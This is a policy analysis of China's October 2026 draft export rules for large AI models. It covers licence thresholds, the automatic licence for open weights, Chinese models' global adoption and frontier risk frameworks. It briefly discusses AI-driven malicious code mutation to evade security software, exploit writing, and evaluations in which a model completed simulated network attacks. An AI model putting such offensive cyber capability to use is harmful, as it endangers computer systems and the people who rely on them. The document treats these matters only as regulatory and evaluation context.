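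DeepSeek's rules have several features of a safety measure, whoever prompted them. The company ties its limits to dangerous abilities, tests models before release and withholds risky weights from both Chinese and foreign users. MiniMax's domestic-only access is consistent with a mixture of safety concerns and rivalry.

Voluntary limits could reduce the pressure on Beijing to write its own rule, but they could also increase it. A company that holds back a model loses customers to any rival that publishes one, and under DeepSeek's levels the rival's release weakens the case for holding back. Careful developers would therefore gain from a rule that bound everyone, and officials could base one on the levels DeepSeek has already written.

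## What the October 2026 export rules restrict, and why

The four views disagree first about whether Beijing has already begun to restrict open weights. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the export catalogue that would add large AI models. The ministries would require a licence to export the largest and most capable models, but would grant it automatically to a developer that makes its model open. For published weights the draft is therefore much milder than a ban, though commentators soon called it China's "AI ban". The ministries would also forbid the export of AI technology for generating malicious code. It is unclear whether that prohibition could cover a general-purpose model.

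### The forty technologies

The commerce ministry's text of the announcement, 商务部 (2026), covers 40 technologies, of which 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The AI technologies concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. An annex lists all 40 and, for most, sets a technical level at which control begins. The ministries propose to prohibit the export of 14 technologies and restrict the export of the other 26, but these totals cover all three fields.

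Two of the AI items concern hacking. The ministries would prohibit the export of technology for AI-driven "generation and mutation" of malicious code. Mutation presumably means rewriting a harmful program so that security software no longer detects it. The ministries would restrict, but not prohibit, the export of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, which means finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Defenders also need to find these flaws in order to repair them, which may explain the milder treatment.

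A detailed account of the other AI items comes from the magazine Nanfengchuang, where 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, goes through the annex's technical limits.

| Technology | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Trained on China's "core data" and then used to provide a service | Trained on "important data", or above any one of three limits: 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models |
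| Agents | High-performance agents built wholly or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above set levels of planning, teamwork or tool use |
| Hacking | Generation and mutation of malicious code | Vulnerability discovery |
| Chips | None mentioned | Advanced designs for AI processors, flash storage and memory, for example at 14 nanometres or finer |
| Computing clusters | None mentioned | Methods for linking and managing 10,000 or more AI chips |

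Core data and important data are legal categories for information that could harm the country if it leaked. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), explains that the data rules apply to models of any size. Exporting a small model trained on secret geological surveys could therefore be unlawful even if nobody could use its answers to cause harm.

The limits on size, compute and rank cover different models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). According to 荣, so does Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, but 荣 places it in the top ten, and that rank alone would bring it under the rules.

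A model can exceed the size limit while staying far below the compute limit, because most very large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters in use times the number of words or word fragments in the training data. If a 2-trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters at a time and trained on 40 trillion fragments, training would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly an eighth of the limit.

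Rank is harder to apply, because it depends on what competitors release and on who does the ranking. A model could drop to eleventh place a week before its release without becoming less dangerous, and a small model with one dangerous skill might never enter the top ten. Unlike Huang Li's negative list, which would measure danger directly, all of these limits measure it indirectly at best.

The limits for agents come closer to measuring what a system can do. As 荣 describes them, an agent would need a licence if it could do any of the following:

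- break a task into at least 20 linked steps, with at least 80 per cent accuracy in the breakdown and 90 per cent success on the steps
- coordinate at least 60 agents at once, with 85 per cent consistency, in no more than twice the time a single agent takes
- work with at least 200 outside tools, choosing the right one at least 90 per cent of the time and combining three or more with similar success.

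荣 thinks these limits could affect agent software from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu if the companies transferred it abroad. Separate limits cover agents that make decisions within 200 milliseconds, control at least ten units and beat 90 per cent of people at standard games. They could apply to the software behind systems such as Tencent's Juewu, though not to the games themselves.

### How openness changes the treatment

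Which licence a restricted model needs depends largely on how the model reaches foreign users. The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained the main cases to Xinhua in the report by 谢 and 黄.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| They use technology that is already public | Outside the rules |
| The developer makes it open source | Automatic licence |
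| They use an API, website, app or online software service | Outside the rules |
| They run a lightweight version on their own device | Outside the rules |
| The developer installs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| The developer installs it elsewhere abroad, such as on a customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

The spokesperson said that automatic licences would let companies export almost as soon as they filed. The business news outlet Caixin reads the draft the same way in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). It says that models above 2 trillion parameters face restrictions, but models that are already open fall outside the rules and developers can get automatic licences to open others.

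The rules make it easier to release a restricted model to everyone than to supply it to one customer. To install an unpublished restricted model on the servers of a Brazilian hospital, Moonshot would need an ordinary licence, and officials could ask who the hospital was and what it wanted. But Moonshot would automatically get a licence to publish the same weights for everyone, including criminals with enough computing power to run them. It could then install the model at the hospital without another licence, because the weights would already be public.

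A rule designed mainly to prevent misuse would restrict open releases more tightly than private transfers, not exempt them. The exemption makes more sense if officials want to encourage open source while keeping control over private transfers of technology. It also gives developers a reason to publish, since closed models don't qualify. 荣 mentions ERNIE 5.0 as an example.

The official explanation does not define "open source", so it is unclear whether a developer qualifies if it publishes weights under a licence that forbids some uses, or makes people apply before downloading them. It is also unclear how the exemption for public technology applies when a developer updates a model, because the new weights and the data and methods used to train them are not public, even though the old weights are.

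Even an automatic licence would give the state advance notice of a release, which it did not have while large models were in the free class. Under the draft, publishing a restricted model's weights would count as an export, so the developer would have to apply for a licence first. Officials could then privately ask the company to wait, even if the formal procedure gave them no reason to refuse.

### Registration while the draft is pending

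Since 16 October, anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies has first had to register and provide information on a commerce ministry website. The requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, and it covers exports that had begun but were not complete when the ministries announced it.

According to China's Ministry of Commerce, a company must register if it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can also require registration in other cases by issuing a notice. Companies must report the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the export.

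These questions, like the older export procedure, suit a sale much better than a free download. But an open licence gives people everywhere permission to use the model, so publishing weights could count as licensing technology for use abroad. The ministry could settle a dispute with a developer over this by using its power to add cases by notice.

DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered within a week of the announcement, then completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to 玉渊谭天. The commentary does not name the models or say which company did which. The claim comes from state media, in an article meant to reassure companies and foreign readers that China was not closing its doors.

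If the account is accurate, developers were treating at least some open releases as exports they had to register, and officials were letting them proceed. The account does not show that anyone had judged the models safe, because registration is not a licence and the main details the Ministry of Commerce requests do not include safety test results.

Z.ai also released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model that month, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), published on 22 October. The announcement had evidently not stopped Chinese developers from publishing weights.

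### How the draft might change

The public had until 15 November to comment, and the catalogue was still a draft in late October. A final version would replace the registration duty with the licensing rules, so anyone relying on the draft's terms should check whether the ministries have since issued one.

In the previous full revision, the commerce ministry invited comments from 30 December 2022 to 28 January 2023, and the final catalogue appeared on 21 December 2023, nearly eleven months after comments closed. At the same pace, the current revision would be finished in October 2027. The ministries can act much faster, as they did over TikTok's algorithm in 2020.

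Companies persuaded officials to soften the last draft. The ministry proposed seven new entries, but the final catalogue added four. 段, 鲁 and colleagues (2024), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write in *因时而变* that officials also narrowed or clarified some of the new entries on frontier technology after hearing from industry.

Something similar may already have happened this time. Officials began work on the AI entries in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies before publishing. Two lawyers who took part, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei of the firm Dacheng, told 玉渊谭天 that the published draft included many of the companies' suggestions and that the technical limits had changed to keep up with the industry. The July reports of talks at the commerce ministry mentioned possible limits on foreign downloads of weights. By October the ministries were offering automatic licences for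 open releases, so developers may have persuaded them not to impose such limits, at least for now.

### A model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou is about to publish a general-purpose model with 1.5 trillion parameters. Training it took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and it ranks about fifteenth in the world. The training data contained no state secrets. Most customers will use the model for office work and programming, but when the company's engineers gave it the source code of a popular web server, it found several serious flaws that human experts had missed.

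The start-up has to classify the model itself. The financial site JRJ, which reprinted the ministry's full answers to reporters, quotes the spokesperson as saying that exporters should judge whether their technology falls under the interim registration rules, and can consult the ministries if they have difficulty. The company could reach any of these conclusions:

| Classification | Why it might apply | Effect on publishing the weights |
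|---|---|---|
| Not listed | The model is below every limit for large models, and finding flaws is only one of its uses | No export licence needed |
| Restricted large model | It rises into the world's top ten before release | Automatic licence |
| Restricted agent | The company also publishes software that lets the model plan and use tools above the set levels | Automatic licence |
| Restricted vulnerability discovery | The model itself counts as technology for finding flaws | Automatic licence |
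| Prohibited malicious code generation | The model can also write programs that exploit the flaws | Probably unlawful |

The choice between the first and fourth rows depends on what "technology" means. If officials mean any model that can scan code, run it and confirm each flaw, almost every good programming model would need a licence. But if they mean only specialised systems in which a model does this work, a general model could fall outside the controls even if it found more flaws than any of those systems. The difference would be small for an open release, because the ministry promises automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technologies in general.

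The last row matters much more. Security researchers often write an exploit, a short program that takes advantage of a flaw, to show that the flaw is real. If the start-up's model writes working exploits, defenders can use them to decide which repairs are urgent, and criminals can use them to break into computers. An official could therefore say that the model generates malicious code, even if the company says it built a testing tool.

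The ministry's wording leaves this unclear. In the full answers, the spokesperson first describes the prohibited item as "AI-driven" generation of malicious code, but later calls it "autonomously" AI-driven. The second version might cover only a system that creates and alters attack programs without human direction. In that case, it would not cover a model that writes an exploit when an engineer asks for one, and many capable models could still be released.

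If officials classified the model as prohibited, the start-up might still ask for the automatic licence that the ministry offers for open-source AI. The spokesperson said in the biomedicine section that some automatic licences cover only restricted items, but did not say this about the open-source AI licence. The start-up could argue that the difference was deliberate.

The argument is probably wrong, because companies cannot get a licence for prohibited technologies under the general rules. CSET describes these technologies as barred from leaving China "under any circumstances". Liu Hongmei likewise told 玉渊谭天 that companies will be able to apply for licences for restricted technologies but may not export prohibited ones.

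The biomedicine rules also suggest that the drafters understood this. The rules would prohibit the export of certain Chinese-owned platforms for cell and gene therapy, but the drafters still wanted companies to be able to license them to foreign partners. They put such licensing outside the scope of the rules instead of offering an automatic licence, as they did for a restricted technology, the discovery of new targets for these therapies. If they had wanted developers to be able to publish prohibited AI technology, they could have used the same kind of exclusion.

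The start-up could also argue that its technology was already public. If anyone can download another model that writes exploits equally well, the general method is already known. But the start-up's weights are new, and its model might be cheaper to run or find different flaws. The exemption refers to technologies already in the public domain, but includes no standard for how similar a new model must be to an existing one to qualify.

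A cautious company would ask the ministries before publishing. According to 玉渊谭天, companies are now more concerned with whether clearer practical guidance will follow. Until officials provide it, the decision about a model like this one will depend more on what they tell the company in private than on the text of the rules.

If the model were only restricted, the company could avoid the problem by keeping the weights on its own servers, because the rules don't cover hosted access to restricted models. The ministry has not said that hosted access to prohibited models is also outside the rules. A foreign customer could get malicious code through an API without having the weights.

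### What the list suggests about motive

The ministry gives safety reasons for the hacking item. Its spokesperson told 谢 and 黄 that malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems, and that it could endanger both China and humanity if "non-state actors" or other malicious parties obtained it. The ministry's statement, quoted by Chan, also mentions "ensuring that AI remains under human control". This is a concern about misuse, since criminals and terrorists are not China's commercial rivals, though officials may also be thinking of foreign intelligence agencies.

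One of the biomedicine items supports this interpretation. The ministries would prohibit exports of certain technologies involving disease-causing microorganisms, citing their effects on human health and biosecurity. A Chinese company might lose some business as a result, but these technologies are dangerous regardless of who owns them.

Safety is a much less convincing explanation for other items. The prohibition covers the cell-therapy platforms only if they have independent Chinese intellectual property, but Chinese ownership of a patent does not make a treatment more dangerous. In solar power, the ministries would restrict the engineering of polysilicon plants that can make at least 30,000 tonnes a year on a single production line. The ministry cites the use of solar technology in spacecraft, drones and defence. That could explain controls on unusually efficient cells, but a factory's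 output has more to do with the cost of ordinary solar panels.

The chip entries would also protect know-how. 荣 writes that they are mainly meant to stop foreign companies from using joint ventures to obtain Chinese designs, while finished chips can still be sold abroad. If officials were worried about what foreigners might do with Chinese computing power, they would have more reason to control the finished chips.

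State-media and magazine accounts also stress national advantage. 玉渊谭天 says the system will let regulators carry out "targeted interception" of transfers that threaten national security, including sensitive technology leaving China disguised as ordinary business. It also expects the rules to give China more influence over international standards. 荣 describes a new stage in which "technology sovereignty" comes first, and treats the sale of Manus to Meta as an important reason for the change. These are commentators' interpretations, but they fit the registration rules, which cover a company that passes into foreign ownership even if none of its products is dangerous.

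The choice of legal instrument is weaker evidence of officials' motives. CISTEC (2023), a Japanese centre that studies trade controls, says in *中国における「輸出禁止・輸出制限技術リスト」の施行について* that the catalogue comes under China's foreign trade law. China's controls on gallium, germanium and graphite rest mainly on a separate export control law concerned with security. This difference is only weak evidence that officials see AI as a trade matter, because, as CISTEC also notes, the catalogue has included many security-related technologies since 2020. The commerce ministry's department for trade in services ran the consultation on the previous draft, and its bureau of security and control is running this one.

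The list therefore reflects mixed motives, but the items that protect Chinese industry mostly concern private sales, licensing and company takeovers rather than open weights. A developer that wants to publish a very large model can get an automatic licence, even though American companies would be free to download and study it. Officials who mainly wanted to keep Chinese models from rivals would be unlikely to have made this exception.

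Apart from the rules on secret data and on agents built for sensitive state work, the ban on malicious code is the prohibition most likely to stop an open release, and safety is the most natural explanation for it. This supports the view that Beijing will hold back only the most dangerous models, but only weakly, because the ministries have not said that the ban applies to general models and propose no safety test to show which models it covers.

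The ministry has adopted some of the vocabulary of tiered governance. Its spokesperson said, in answers reprinted by JRJ, that the automatic licences and other exceptions reflected "tiered and classified management". But the draft's tiers depend mostly on the kind of transaction, whereas Chen Bing's scheme bases them on the technology.

### The American rule that exempted published weights

The closest foreign precedent is the withdrawn US rule of January 2025, which exempted published weights. Chinese officials could easily get the details because the research institute 赛迪智库 (2025) issued a Chinese summary, *人工智能扩散框架*, within a week of the withdrawal. The institute said it hoped to help the relevant government departments.

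Both governments chose 10²⁶ operations as their figure for training compute and treated published models more leniently than private ones. They treated destinations differently. The American rule included exceptions for countries that raised no security or foreign policy concerns. 玉渊谭天 contrasts this with China's approach, which it calls non-discriminatory and based on objective technical measures. The contrast is not complete, because China also promises easier exports for some cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

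A more important difference for open weights is that the Chinese draft requires developers to apply for a licence each time they publish a restricted model, although approval is automatic. The American rule left publication outside the licensing system, so developers would not have had to tell the government before posting their weights. If Chinese officials later decided that open models had become too dangerous, or too valuable to share, they could replace automatic approval with a review of each release under the same system.

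## How far Chinese models have spread and what China gains

The October draft still lets developers publish their largest models with an automatic licence. If Beijing blocked releases instead, it would lose some of what Chinese models have gained abroad, and how much would depend on which models it blocked. Chinese models are now the most common starting point for people who build on open weights, and officials hope to turn that popularity into goodwill and influence over technical rules. But most downloads are of models small enough to run on a single computer, and a rule aimed at the most capable models would not affect those.

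### Downloads

Nobody knows how many people use Chinese open models. Anyone can run a downloaded model on their own machines, so no central source has complete usage data, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out. Most estimates start from the download counts that Hugging Face publishes for each model.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) provides the most useful download count for language models. It tracks about 1,500 of the main open models and leaves out image generators and other specialised systems. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, against 723 million for American models. Qwen alone had 942 million, about four-fifths of the Chinese total.

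These figures don't show how many users the models have, because Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files as a download, including requests from other software. A programming team may set up automatic tests that fetch a small model every time someone changes the code, which adds many downloads without adding users. A bank may download a large model once, copy it to its own servers and use it for years. The count also excludes downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

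The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's own mid-year report, gives an extreme case. Software downloaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that converts text into numbers for searching, 1.55 billion times in seven months, but only 5,156 users had clicked "like" on it.

China's share also depends heavily on which models the count includes. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) released the weekly download history of 851,000 models of all kinds in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Meinhardt and colleagues put China narrowly ahead of the United States across the whole site. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* uses the study's figures for popular new models, which show a much wider lead.

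| Measure on Hugging Face | Period | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of all models | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% (US 15.8%) | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Downloads of popular new models | 2025 | 44.2% (US 27.9%) | The Decoder |
| Cumulative downloads of the main language models | To March 2026 | About 56% (US 35%) | Lambert and Brand |
| New adaptations of those language models | February 2026 | 70% | Lambert and Brand |

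The shares in the first row look low partly because models uploaded by individuals and groups with no clear home country account for about half of all downloads, according to Hugging Face (2026). Some of these models may be adapted from Qwen, but a count by country would not include them in China's share.

Alibaba's own claim of 3 billion Qwen downloads needs more care, because sources differ on the period it covers. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Qwen reached that total in six months. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026), from China's trade-promotion council, describes it as a cumulative total across all platforms. Qwen leads in either case, since Hugging Face recorded about 2.05 billion Qwen downloads on its own site in 2026 up to mid-August, compared with 418 million for Google's models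 and 227 million for Meta's.

### Models built on Qwen

A derivative is a model made by adapting another. In February 2026, Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, 27,000 of Meta's Llama and 6,000 of DeepSeek. By August, Qwen had 151,448, and developers were adding about 200 a day, according to a report quoted by Constellation Research (2026). Alibaba claims more than 300,000. It may be counting more loosely, because in February over 200,000 entries on Hugging Face had a Qwen tag, far more than the number that listed Qwen as their base model.

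Derivatives are better evidence of interest than downloads, since somebody has to make and upload each one, but most are fairly slight. In Hugging Face's dataset *hf derivatives monthly*, 94,320 of 134,553 Qwen derivatives are adapters, which are small files of changes that a user loads on top of the original weights. Another 9,564 are compressed copies. Of all models on Hugging Face, 85.6 per cent have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. The derivative count is therefore mainly a measure of which model developers choose when they want to try something, and shouldn't be read as a number of products. Developers' habit of choosing Qwen is still valuable to Alibaba.

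A few derivatives matter much more than the rest. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on China's Qwen, the Jamestown Foundation notes, even though American base models were available. The US coding company Cursor fine-tuned its Composer model from a large Chinese one, according to the Interconnects newsletter article *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. The AI Wire reports that most American open models released in 2026 with more than 100 billion parameters were also built on Chinese models.

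The evidence from poorer countries is thinner. The Jamestown Foundation, citing MIT Technology Review and the research organisation RAND, says Chinese models have spread quickly across Africa and Latin America. Rai adds that Alibaba sells Qwen to companies in Africa and South-East Asia through its cloud service, a service many of its rivals cannot match there.

### Use on OpenRouter

Download counts don't measure how much a model is used afterward. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to the model they choose, publishes how much text each model handles, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words).

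In the week to 22 November 2026, six of the nine busiest models on OpenRouter were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). They processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, while the other three, all American, processed 19 trillion. Chinese models ranked first for the thirtieth week in a row. A year earlier, only one Chinese model had been in the top nine.

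Chinese state media have presented such figures as world totals. In *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, an October article in the Global Times, Chu (2026) says that "AI models worldwide" processed 172 trillion tokens in a week, but that figure covers only OpenRouter's traffic. Yicai Global, also a Chinese outlet, warns its readers against treating the platform's figures as world totals. OpenRouter does not record requests sent directly to a developer, through a large cloud company, to a company's own servers or through a consumer app. ByteDance's Doubao app had more than 100 million daily users in December 2025, and their conversations would not appear in the ranking, nor would those of people using ChatGPT.

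The ranking also doesn't cover all usage on OpenRouter. In that November week, about 80 trillion tokens went to models outside the top nine, and the reports don't break those tokens down by country.

Token counts are no better than downloads at showing how many people use a model. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) estimates that 79 per cent of tokens in November came from accounts that behave like agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task. An agent usually sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step. In October, the average request from an agent-like account contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for an account that behaves like a person. One company running agents overnight can therefore use more tokens than thousands of people asking questions. Such a company is very sensitive to price, which favours cheap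 Chinese models. One DeepSeek model handled 31 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in the week to 22 November.

The download and token figures have different flaws, but both show the same trend. Since early 2025, Chinese open weights have gone from a minority choice to the usual one among developers who pick their own models. Their spread among the general public is much less clear.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

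China has tried to turn this popularity into diplomatic standing through the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's conference speech. Graylin and colleagues report that the founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Serbia, Brazil and Cuba, but no major Western democracy. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, and cooperation centres with the African Union and ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states.

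The Jamestown Foundation compares the organisation with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China began setting up in 2014. In both cases, Beijing created an institution to give developing countries something they wanted, before Washington offered an alternative. The bank provided finance, and the new organisation mainly offers access to models.

China cannot withhold a model it has already published, whereas a bank can refuse the next loan to a government that displeases it. Brazil could have downloaded Qwen without signing any agreement, and countries that did not sign one can download it now. Open weights may therefore earn China gratitude, but they give it little leverage.

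Members would need to get something that outsiders do not. This could be training places, help with computing power, or the easier technology exports that the commerce ministry promised them in October. Early access to a model that China was withholding from everyone else would be worth more than any of these. So closing the best models could make membership more attractive, although China would find it harder to present itself as the country that shares its technology with the whole world.

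Developing countries seem to want what China is offering. In submissions to a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva earlier in July, governments put building their own capacity first, while most non-governmental groups put safety first. Alvin Wang Graylin thinks China wants to use the new organisation to set standards and make members dependent before the UN agrees on anything binding. But he also thinks that what members actually get will be much the same as what a fund proposed by Guterres would provide.

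The list of founders is only modest evidence of new soft power. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela had reasons to join a Chinese-led body long before Qwen existed. The signatures of Brazil and Indonesia are stronger evidence, since both also have close ties with the West. But neither country gave up American models by signing, and at the time of the conference the organisation had not yet produced a substantive programme of work.

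### Whether technology carries rules with it

In Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei's view, technology carries rules with it, which implies a deeper influence. Zhang considers this influence "more sustainable and more persuasive" than exporting rules alone. From the American side, Luong similarly warns that the United States could lose the ability to set the standards and norms for AI development.

Both are predictions. The evidence so far is strongest for engineering methods. DeepSeek's R1 helped popularise very large models that use only some of their parameters for each word, and the practice of training models to reason in steps before they answer. Luong says both methods are now standard in leading models. But American companies adopted them because they worked, and did not accept any Chinese rule in doing so.

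Chinese models have spread partly by fitting into foreign standards. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Both licences are American and let users modify, sell and redistribute what they download. Most people who run models on an ordinary computer use GGUF, a file format that developers outside China created. By August 2026, Hugging Face held 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into this format, of which Qwen's own team had published 54. Foreign volunteers and companies, using their own tools, had done nearly all the work of making Qwen convenient to use.

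If Zhang and Xu are right about governance norms, some countries that build on Qwen should begin to copy Chinese security assessments, risk grades or content rules. There is little public evidence of this so far. Singapore's choice of Qwen shows that its engineers thought the model was good, but it is not evidence that its regulators will follow Beijing. A government could also adopt a Chinese-style rule because it liked the rule, whichever models its companies used. To tell whether using the models leads governments to copy the rules, a researcher would have to compare the laws of heavy and light adopters over several years.

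Some norms may spread through the weights. Chinese developers train their models to treat political subjects in approved ways, and an adapter leaves the original weights in place. If an Indonesian company adds an adapter to train Qwen on its products, the resulting chatbot may still answer questions about Taiwan as Qwen does, because nobody thought to change that. This would give China influence over what chatbots say, though not over law. The influence would be fragile, because any user who objects can retrain the model, and that freedom is what makes open weights attractive abroad.

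### Distrust, bans and weak revenue

Chinese models' success abroad has also met resistance, most of all in the United States. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that after the release of Kimi K3 in July, US officials accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. The officials then floated measures including emergency powers over commercial transactions, a ban on Chinese models in government systems and warning letters from financial regulators.

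In a letter, 179 AI companies asked the US administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later signed it. Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted policies to stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models.

The companies' letter suggests that American businesses would prefer to keep Chinese models, although its signatories were mainly defending open weights in general. If Washington did exclude the models, Beijing would lose part of the benefit of publishing them, so it would give up less by closing them.

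Distrust of China would also drive customers away if developers switched from open weights to hosted access, starting with the customers who worry most. An American or European bank that would never send customer data to a server in China can run Chinese weights on its own machines. Zhipu's product director has said that customers in the American market would not accept the company's API.

So far the spread has earned China much less money than attention. By late November, open-weight models from all countries handled 78 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens, but customers spent nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models. In writing software, the largest category of spending, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 per cent of the money and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 per cent, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈,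 2026).

Low prices explain much of the gap. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 cost a quarter as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and had the same score on a combined index of benchmarks.

Chinese labs nonetheless need foreign customers. Graylin and colleagues report that text models earn little inside China, so demand from abroad is now the labs' main source of growth. A rule that cut off all foreign access would hurt them badly. If a rule stopped only the publication of weights, the labs would lose customers unwilling to use the developer's own service, but they could earn more from those who are willing.

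### What closing only the top tier would cost

If Beijing held back only its most capable models, the download figures would hardly change. Lambert and Brand list the most-downloaded models in each size class as of 23 May 2026, and the Chinese leaders were these:

| Parameters | Most-downloaded Chinese model | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 108 million |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 206.8 million |
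| 7–9 billion | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 133.8 million |
| 10–50 billion | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 37.6 million |
| 50–100 billion | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct | 15.3 million |
| 100–250 billion | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 4.4 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 million |

The 2-billion-parameter Qwen model had more downloads than the ten most popular models above 250 billion parameters, which had about 119 million combined. All ten were well below the 2-trillion-parameter limit in the October draft, though a limit based on world ranking could have applied to some of them when they were new.

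By a rough calculation, Qwen models under 10 billion parameters account for about three-fifths of all downloads of Chinese models. Models of that size make up about 75 per cent of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, and Qwen has 44 per cent of those, or about a third of all downloads. Chinese models of every size make up about 56 per cent. The true figure may be a little different, because Lambert and Brand did not clean all their data in the same way. The share that a top-tier rule would spare is certainly larger, because it would also include small models from other Chinese developers and every mid-sized model.

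Downloads exaggerate the importance of small models, however. Automatic tests mostly fetch small ones, and a cloud company that downloads a giant model once may serve thousands of customers with it. Token counts avoid this problem, and lighter models still lead. Of the 111 trillion tokens that went to the leading Chinese models in the week to 22 November, about 103 trillion went to four with "Flash" in their names, a label developers give to the faster, cheaper version of a model. "Flash" is not a measure of size, and a strict rule might still cover one of the four. But the customers who use Chinese models most heavily are mostly not paying for China's best ones.

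Customers might keep their access even if officials stopped a release. The October draft doesn't cover hosted access, so a customer could still send requests to DeepSeek's own servers. But customers would lose the competition among the many companies that host open models, which helps keep prices low.

The losses would fall mainly on a smaller but disproportionately important group of users. Interconnects calls large open models "crucial tools" for American start-ups that fine-tune their own systems, as Cursor did. Software companies pay for Kimi K3.1 Pro because it is near the frontier. The stock-market shock after R1 and the alarm in Washington over Kimi K3 were also reactions to China's strongest models. A new 2-billion-parameter Qwen would not have alarmed Washington. China's reputation as a technological equal depends on releases like these, and a developer that offered only hosted access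 would have to earn that reputation without letting outsiders examine the model.

A rule against releasing the largest models would hurt some Chinese companies far more than others. Alibaba and Tencent publish models in the full range of sizes. Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai publish almost nothing below 70 billion parameters, according to The AI Wire, so the rule could cover most of what Moonshot gives away. Moonshot could respond by keeping its large models private and publishing smaller ones trained on their outputs. Users often want the smaller model just as much. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, almost exactly as many as R1 itself.

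China would therefore lose fairly little by holding back a few models, and concern for its influence abroad is a much better argument against a general ban than against such a narrow restriction. It would lose more if the restriction lasted while foreign competitors improved. Among models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b already had 37.8 million downloads by May, more than eight times as many as the leading Chinese model. Meta and Nvidia released new open models in the summer. Beijing could probably delay a flagship model for six months without losing many developers, but if an American company published an equally good model in the meantime, some developers would switch to it permanently.

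## How capable a model would have to be

Beijing could hold back a few of its strongest models without losing much abroad, so the case for doing so depends mainly on how dangerous they are. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 could occasionally complete a simulated attack on a company network by itself, although it was well behind the best American models. There is much less public evidence on whether Chinese models could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon.

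### Red lines and yellow lines

DeepSeek's December 2026 policy on open releases cites the red-line categories of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. The framework is voluntary and separate from TC260's similarly named guidance.

The framework's basic method dates from version 1.0, which the two organisations published in July 2025. A red line marks an intolerable risk, and a yellow line gives early warning. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai laboratory used these lines to sort recent models into zones. A model in the green zone needs only routine monitoring. One in the yellow zone needs stronger protections and controlled deployment, and one in the red zone should not be developed or deployed further. A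 developer can hardly control deployment after publishing the weights, so for open models the yellow line may matter as much as the red one.

The researchers place a model by considering where people will use it, who might cause harm with it, and what it would enable them to do. The same skill at writing cyberattack code is therefore more worrying in a model that anyone can download than in one offered through a service that records what its customers do.

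| Risk area | Result for the models tested by July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone |
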